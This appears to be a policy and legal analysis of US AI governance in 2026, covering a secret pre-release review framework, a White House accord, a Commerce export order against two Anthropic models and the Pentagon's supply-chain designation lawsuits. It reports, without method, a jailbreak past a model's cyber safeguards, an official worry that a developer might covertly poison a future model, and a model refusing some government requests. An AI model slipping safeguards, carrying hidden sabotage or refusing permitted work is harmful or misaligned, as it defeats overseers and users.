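The first letter came from five Democratic senators: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. Senator Schiff's office (2026) published it on 3 August, the day before the White House meeting. The senators wrote to six senior officials, among them the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and the White House chief of staff. They worried that unpredictable restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese ones, and they asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days on nine points:

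- the public process and standards for deciding that a model is dangerous enough to restrict
- the legal powers that officials would use, including whether they would apply export controls to foreigners inside the United States
- which agencies and officials evaluate the risk and decide
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how an affected company gets notice, offers evidence and appeals
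- the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting a restriction, and for telling an isolated jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) from an unacceptable danger
- the legal basis for changes to a model that officials request, formally or informally, and how they record those requests
- how they will avoid cutting off US customers, allies, infrastructure operators and foreign employees who pose no risk
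- whether their actions towards Anthropic and OpenAI encourage customers to adopt foreign models

A full answer would have given outsiders much of the information that the preamble to an ordinary rule contains. The request about informal changes is the most astute of the nine because if an official asks for a change by telephone and the company agrees, there may be no document for a court, an auditor or a journalist to find.

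On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the president asking him to release the framework, though they accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, published the letter. The groups wanted the framework released partly because Congress was working on its own rules and needed to see the administration's. They also argued that sharing it only with the largest companies would entrench those companies. The signatories included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, as well as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which seldom join them in asking for more government disclosure about regulation.

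*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators sent the third letter in October, asking how far industry had influenced the framework. Companies are already known to have marked up the draft before officials finished it, but outsiders can't tell which of their changes officials accepted.

None of the three letters got the framework published. Officials may have replied to the senators in private, but any reply settled little publicly. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

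The documented reply went to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). By mid-September it had received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of them blacked out. The nonprofit then narrowed its request to the framework, the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order had also created.

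On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, went through the index that came with it. An index of this kind describes each withheld document and gives the reason for withholding it. This one contains some surprises:

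- The framework is a seven-page Word file dated 31 July. The government is withholding it partly under the exemption for national security, and says that releasing such records could cause "grave damage". That exemption protects only classified material, yet in August a White House official had talked as if the framework were unclassified. Either the official spoke loosely or the government classified it later.
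- For the legal authority behind the framework, the government points to a single record, a draft of the executive order dated 24 May. It predates the finished framework by more than two months.
- Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared. The earliest dates from 25 June, so officials were deciding who could have a model five weeks before they finished the framework. The government says that the names come from confidential customer lists.

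The government also calls the framework part of its internal deliberations. Courts usually let agencies withhold drafts and advice on this ground, but not a policy they have adopted, and officials had shown the framework to a group of companies. The separate privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover finished documents. As of early November, no ruling on these claims was publicly known.

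The lawsuit, which rested on a legal duty to reply, achieved more than the letters. It produced a title, a date, a page count and some evidence of how officials use the scheme.

The senators may soon have a stronger tool, the subpoena. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, as Law Street Media's *Who Doesn’t Like Stephen Miller?* reports, so from January they will control the committees that can issue one. The White House can still resist by claiming executive privilege.

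### The accord

The White House did publish its next agreement with the industry, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of xAI) signed it on 29 September. Unlike the framework, which covers what the government may examine before a release, the Accord covers how companies should control their own models throughout training and use.

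The companies made four commitments, and on 3 December they agreed on dates with the administration, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Commitment | What the companies agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop them entering systems they shouldn't | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
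| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor that assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs | "Aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The president called it "morally binding". A few days after the signing, he also announced a task force meant to hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it must report within 120 days, by early February. Consulting these groups is at least a start, though the task force apparently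 has no duty to answer them.

Some lawyers and commentators think the Accord has more force than it seems to, because the promises are public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company said publicly that an outside auditor checks its safety controls, won business partly because of that claim, and never hired an auditor, the FTC could argue that it misled customers about something that mattered to them. A Cato Institute commentary on the Accord welcomes this as a way to punish bad actors without a new regulator.

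The FTC has acted on broken promises before. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and obtained an order, and in 2019 it fined the company $5 billion for violating that order. The fine came eight years after the accusation, a long time in AI, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to get an order and wait for the company to violate it.

The method would work best for promises that a company clearly keeps or breaks, such as hiring an auditor by the end of December. It would work badly for the promise of "robust" internal controls because, as the Cato commentary points out, the Accord doesn't say who decides what is robust. It wouldn't cover a new developer that never signed, because that developer has made no promise. A signatory could probably escape by announcing its withdrawal, since a company that openly drops a promise is no longer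 deceiving anyone about it.

Outsiders can't make the FTC bring a case, and customers can't sue under the FTC's statute. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible deception and risks to consumers. But he is also a vice chair of the president's task force, so anyone who wants him to enforce the Accord has to persuade an official who helps run the administration's AI policy. State attorneys general enforce similar laws against deception and would be the obvious officials to ask next.

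### How companies kept their last promises

There is some evidence on how well AI companies keep voluntary promises to a president. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight commitments, including testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. All of the Accord's six signatories except SpaceX made them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

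The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The average for the security of model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

Wang and her co-authors measured whether an outsider could tell that a company had kept its word, which was possible for only about half of the items on their list. The scores therefore don't show that companies broke half their promises. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would score zero on that item, and there are sensible reasons not to describe security measures in public.

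The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring an outside auditor, and it now has deadlines. But the audit reports go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four commitments, as Baker Botts summarises them, requires the company to publish the reports. Anyone who repeats the scoring exercise in 2027 should be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor, but will see the auditor's findings only if the company releases them.

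## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version.

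### Eighteen days

The order came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the administration learned of the jailbreak through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

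Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed online.

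Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed offline. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

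Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for the limited launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes. OpenAI described the government's action as a request rather than an order, so outsiders had no legal decision to challenge.

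### How an order to one company works

BIS usually controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and often follows them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

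Lutnick relied partly on a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security notify a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries. He also cited a section of the 2018 export statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, republished in Dawn, 2026).

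Such a letter binds a company on receipt, without warning and with little explanation. Lutnick named the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no supporting facts. That night, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the bureau doesn't need their approval to impose a licence requirement by letter. He also testified that no interagency review had taken place, S&P Global (2026) reported. BIS doesn't have to notify Congress beforehand either. The export statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 4821*, requires advance notice to one committee in each chamber when the president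 proposes to amend the export regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't amend them.

The letter told Anthropic how to apply for a licence and that the requirement would last "until further notice", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. BIS also has an internal appeal to the under secretary, but he works for Lutnick, who signed the letter. In court, Anthropic could not have argued that the order was arbitrary, because export controls are exempt from that challenge, but it would have had a good case that the order went beyond the statute.

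### Can using a model count as an export?

US rules treat some disclosures of technology to foreign nationals inside the country as "deemed exports", on the reasoning that people take what they learn home. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats that as an export to India.

The rule fits an Anthropic employee who works directly with a model's weights, since the weights are the technology. It fits ordinary users of Fable 5 badly, because they type questions and receive answers without ever seeing the weights or the code. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. BIS also advised in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that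 using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The government could respond that the dangerous export is the model's output. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and those items might include tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack for a user in Moscow, the text itself could be an export. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not name any controlled item that their output would help someone build.

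Another argument is that enough access to a model might amount to a transfer of the technology, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to it and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay replies that the rules already exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though an expert can laboriously work back from a finished program to something like its source code.

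The order was also much wider than its stated purpose. The military intelligence regulation names a limited set of countries, but the ban covered Canadians and Germans as well. A Russian intelligence officer can open an account from Toronto, which would justify checking customers more carefully, but hardly a ban on Anthropic's own Canadian staff, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw.

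On the law, the critics have the better of the argument as far as ordinary users are concerned. No court has decided it.

### An emergency response or licensing without a statute?

The case for the order starts with the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself says finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was the same model with filters added, and a company with a commercial interest in Anthropic's success had found a way past them. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that it refused. In his account, the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, and the export order was a last resort. If officials believed this, they could hardly have spent 60 days taking comments. The restriction also ended within three weeks, after Anthropic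 changed its safeguards.

On the other reading, the administration began licensing AI models without asking Congress for the power. It picked one developer, with which it was already fighting over military contracts, and required official permission for foreign access to that developer's product. It published no standard for imposing or lifting the restriction. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its own release at the government's request.

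Both readings can be true, since officials can face a real danger and still exceed their powers in responding to it. But they differ on how serious the danger was and whether the flaw was the real reason for the order. There is some evidence on both questions.

Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, foreign spies could still have used other models to get everything Amazon had found, despite the ban. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it tested only the examples in Amazon's report. Officials may have feared that the same trick would unlock capabilities beyond those examples.

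The government's own tests could settle much of this. Kessler told the House committee that the risk assessment came from elsewhere in the Commerce Department and pointed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding counts against reading the order as an emergency measure, because the old safeguards were supposedly the reason for it. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the finding because the centre had stopped publishing its results.

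A record of who contacted whom would also help, but no one has published the messages. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release before resorting to export controls (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after Amazon's report, but then it matters how long Anthropic had to respond and what evidence it saw.

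The official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. This was a separate reason from the jailbreak, because fixing either problem would have left the other in place.

The terms on which the order ended support both readings. Anthropic responded directly to the finding by training a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, although the filter also interrupts more harmless coding work. But the company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, share information about jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for official testing, though it says some of this continued earlier work. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick noted a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s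 Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he publicly explained lifting the order by saying the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, from which a developer could not tell what to do differently next time.

Kessler came closest to describing a licensing system. A congressman questioned whether the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who ignored the process in the executive order, and that the industry now knew this. By July, officials were treating the 12 June order as a warning to other developers, whatever they had originally intended. The GPT-5.6 episode is more consistent with this than with the theory that the administration simply wanted to punish Anthropic.

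### Who could push back

Anthropic never sued over the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did on 23 June. Legion, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the export statute. Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the order a week after the suit was filed, and Legion dropped the case, as its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government could therefore use the same legal theory to support another order.

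On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) and requested answers by 26 June. They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and who would decide when access could return. They also asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. In July, Kessler testified that "is informed" letters don't require interagency review. This only partly answered the question about process, because Lutnick had also relied on the emerging-technology section, which has its own requirements.

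The press did more to check the order in the first week than Congress or the courts did. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Until then, lawyers had been guessing at the order's legal basis from Anthropic's description. Without the leak, Legion and the House members would have had much less information to act on.

More than 100 security specialists also objected to the order in an open letter asking the government to lift it, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). They said the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

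Allied governments had no formal channel, even though the order was aimed at their citizens. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order covered its British staff as foreign nationals. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both due at that week's G7 summit in France, so allied leaders may have raised the matter privately.

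As far as the record shows, private negotiation ended the order. Lutnick held regular calls with Anthropic, and the company's engineers met officials almost daily. Rozenshtein thought the government had reason to hurry, because a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Outside pressure may also have made the government more eager to settle, but no public evidence links the outcome to the lawsuit, the open letter or the questions from Congress.

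HSF Kramer concludes that companies in Anthropic's position may get faster results by cooperating than by suing. That is probably good advice for a company worth more than $900 billion whose staff can talk to the commerce secretary. But Legion, which was losing business because of the same order, had no part in the talks.

### Safeguards for the next order

Few critics want to take away the government's power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wants the government to have that power under a statute, with a transparent and fair process. The Center for American Progress opposes the administration's system but accepts that presidents may need to restrict a model temporarily. It proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to override the president.

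Requiring written reasons would be the easiest safeguard to add. Officials could act first and explain within a day or two, so the requirement wouldn't delay the response to a real emergency. The company would need the technical evidence to fix the fault or dispute it, while the public could get a summary that leaves out how to perform the jailbreak. The five senators who wrote in August also asked about deadlines for decisions and the standard for emergency action, according to Senator Schiff's office.

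An expiry date would force officials to reconsider an order. If the June order had lapsed after 14 days, Lutnick would have had to justify renewing it on 26 June. He wrote to Anthropic that day, but only about Mythos 5, and gave no reason for keeping Fable offline for its hundreds of millions of users. But a developer might wait out a short order, so officials would need to be able to renew it on new evidence.

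Congress already has a right to notice of changes in the export regulations, and it could extend that right to cover any letter that cuts off a product worldwide. The relevant committees would then learn of such an order from the department instead of from the company's blog. Notice alone would not stop the order, and the president could veto legislation overriding it.

Court review would require the most change to the law, because Congress would have to lift part of the exemption that shields export decisions from it. Review would also have to be fast, because an ordinary lawsuit takes months, while the order lasted eighteen days and Legion sued on the eleventh. A judge could examine classified evidence in private and might well defer to the government on the danger, but could still ask why a concern about Russian and Chinese intelligence required a ban that also covered Canadians.

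Officials could also rely less on private letters. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which capabilities concern it, it could publish a control under its regulations' existing holding category for items not yet classified. Every developer would then know the threshold, and an order against only one of them would be harder to defend.

These safeguards would all apply to orders, but OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without an order. If Congress regulates only formal orders, officials will have a reason to make requests instead. Congress could require officials to record any request to delay or limit a release and report it to the same committees.

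## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the courts

When the June export order arrived, Anthropic was already contesting a different decision in two courts. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had named the company a supply-chain risk and barred its model Claude from defence work. As with other contracting decisions, there was no comment period, but unlike export orders, these designations can be reviewed by courts for arbitrariness. The two courts reviewed this one a month apart and reached opposite results.

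### From a contract clause to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed some offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated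 what AI could do.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 4 March Anthropic received two formal letters, each designating it a supply-chain risk under a different law.

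### Two laws, two courts

Officials had hardly used either law before. Lawfare found only one publicly reported case, from September 2025. Both laws let an agency exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for banning a contractor, but the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The laws differ in how they define the risk, what the government owes the company and who reviews the decision.

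| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defence law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Risk covered | That "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to congressional committees | Before the exclusion, with the alternatives considered | Much the same, but an agency may delay it in an emergency |
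| Notice to the company | None under the statute | Beforehand, with 30 days to reply, but an agency may delay it in an emergency |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2-1, 25 September 2026 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
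| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough |

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation after 17 days, and in August she ruled against the government on nearly every claim.

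The lawsuit forced the government to produce its file. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Pentagon regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, that the model doesn't change by itself, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model before delivery.

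Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same. Anthropic differed in that the Pentagon distrusted it, which Michael had attributed largely to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. She also pointed to an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, telling him that they were "very close" to a deal. Michael is unlikely to have written this if he really expected sabotage.

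Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts by adversaries and doesn't cover a supplier that argues openly over contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his wider boycott. His post had suggested that contractors had to stop using Claude even for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but the government's lawyers said in court that contractors could keep using it for that work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a lawyers' update.

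The ruling also shows that a duty to notify Congress can achieve little by itself. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees. The law required them to discuss the less intrusive measures he had considered, but none did. Congress didn't ask for more, and the omission had no consequence until Anthropic sued.

Even so, Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She granted relief against the agencies carrying out the president's order because he wasn't a party to the case.

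### The appeals court ruling

A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the section 4713 designation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that they found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the model had refused some government users' requests. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Katsas reasoned that if a company was able and willing to enforce its contract through training, a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

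Lin had considered what seem to be the same incidents and treated them as much less serious. The refusals in her record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had apparently asked another supplier about the operation, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

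The main legal disagreement was over motive. Katsas and Rao read "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 broadly, so that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that they had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute. Both rulings can therefore formally stand.

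The concern behind the majority's reading is sensible, because a missile defence failure is about as dangerous whether a spy or a conscientious engineer caused it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argued that Lin had given too little weight to this uncertainty. But the concern is mainly a reason not to buy Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer argued, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government answered in California that declining to buy Claude wouldn't address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memo had never mentioned this problem and that ordinary contracting rules seemed able to handle it.

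The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress wrote the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and she objected to applying it to an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

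Henderson's reading is better because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, and judges usually read such a phrase in light of the words before it. The majority's reading also has no obvious limit, because every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. An official would still have to find that exclusion was necessary, but courts defer most to findings of this kind.

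For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, although the rest of the government may use it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that one court win for the government was enough to put contractors at risk.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argues that the panel turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers practically every government contractor. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

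Anthropic also says that the ruling conflicts with the court's precedents on fair procedure. On 18 August the court decided a case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". It held that the government must warn a company before such a designation, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, unless there is a particular need for urgency. Lin relied on that decision nine days later. Yet in September the panel accepted a process in which Anthropic could respond only after its exclusion. According to the petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the panel treated the procedural failings as harmless because an earlier reply wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning gives a company less protection when the official has already made up his mind.

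*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later the request was still pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the count omits requests the court refused. The apparent conflict with the Hesai decision is a stronger reason to expect a rehearing, since full courts rehear cases partly to keep their own law consistent.

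### Deference and delay

Both courts accepted that judges should defer to the military on national security, but they applied this principle to different questions. Lin asked whether officials really held the fear they described, and the file contained plenty of evidence that they didn't. The appeals court asked whether the fear was reasonable, which is much harder for a judge to deny. Lawsuits work best against officials who have left a poor record. A more careful secretary could have excluded the same company with much less risk of losing in court by saying nothing on social media, obtaining the right assessment and listing some alternatives before rejecting them.

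The cases were also slow by the AI industry's standards. The Pentagon's chief information officer told staff on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that would have ended on 1 September. The appeals court ruled on 25 September, 200 days after Anthropic filed, even though it had expedited the case.

Whether a court would suspend the designation in the meantime mattered more. Lin suspended it in under three weeks. The appeals court refused on 8 April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the appeals court conceded Anthropic couldn't recover the lost business from the government if it won later.

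### Who gets to be in the case

Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that, under the 2018 law, a company has 60 days after receiving notice of its exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's customers received no such notice. More than 100 of them wrote to the company in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

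People worried about surveillance were even less likely to have a case. To have standing, the legal right to sue, a person must show a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a court can remedy. Fear of being watched is rarely enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups lacked standing because they expected the government to intercept their calls but couldn't prove that it was about to. A citizen who feared that the Pentagon would use AI to search her data would probably fail for the same reason. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, there might have been no lawsuit.

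Everyone else could take part only as a friend of the court, an outsider who submits a brief but can't add claims, demand documents or appeal. The D.C. Circuit lists 15 such briefs for Anthropic and one for the government, which came from Thayer. Anthropic's supporters included:

- the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, as well as a group of free speech organisations joined by the Cato Institute
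- TechNet and three other technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity
- former defence secretary Leon Panetta, former service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges
- Catholic moral theologians, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, and a group of investors and businesses that the American Federation of Teachers joined

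The court turned away two others, an individual with a one-page brief and an association that had missed the deadline.

The briefs split 15 to one, but that majority didn't win the case, nor should it have, because judges aren't supposed to count supporters. In California, though, Lin used briefs as evidence that the punishment would deter others from speaking. She quoted the trade associations on cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and she cited 38 AI workers who said the government's actions would discourage professional debate. Their evidence was useful because their own experience was relevant to a question that Anthropic had raised.

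The judges were ruling on how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic, which had refused to allow the military to use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The cases therefore couldn't settle whether the military should use AI for those purposes, and another supplier remained free to allow it.

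## Congress and the fight over a national AI law

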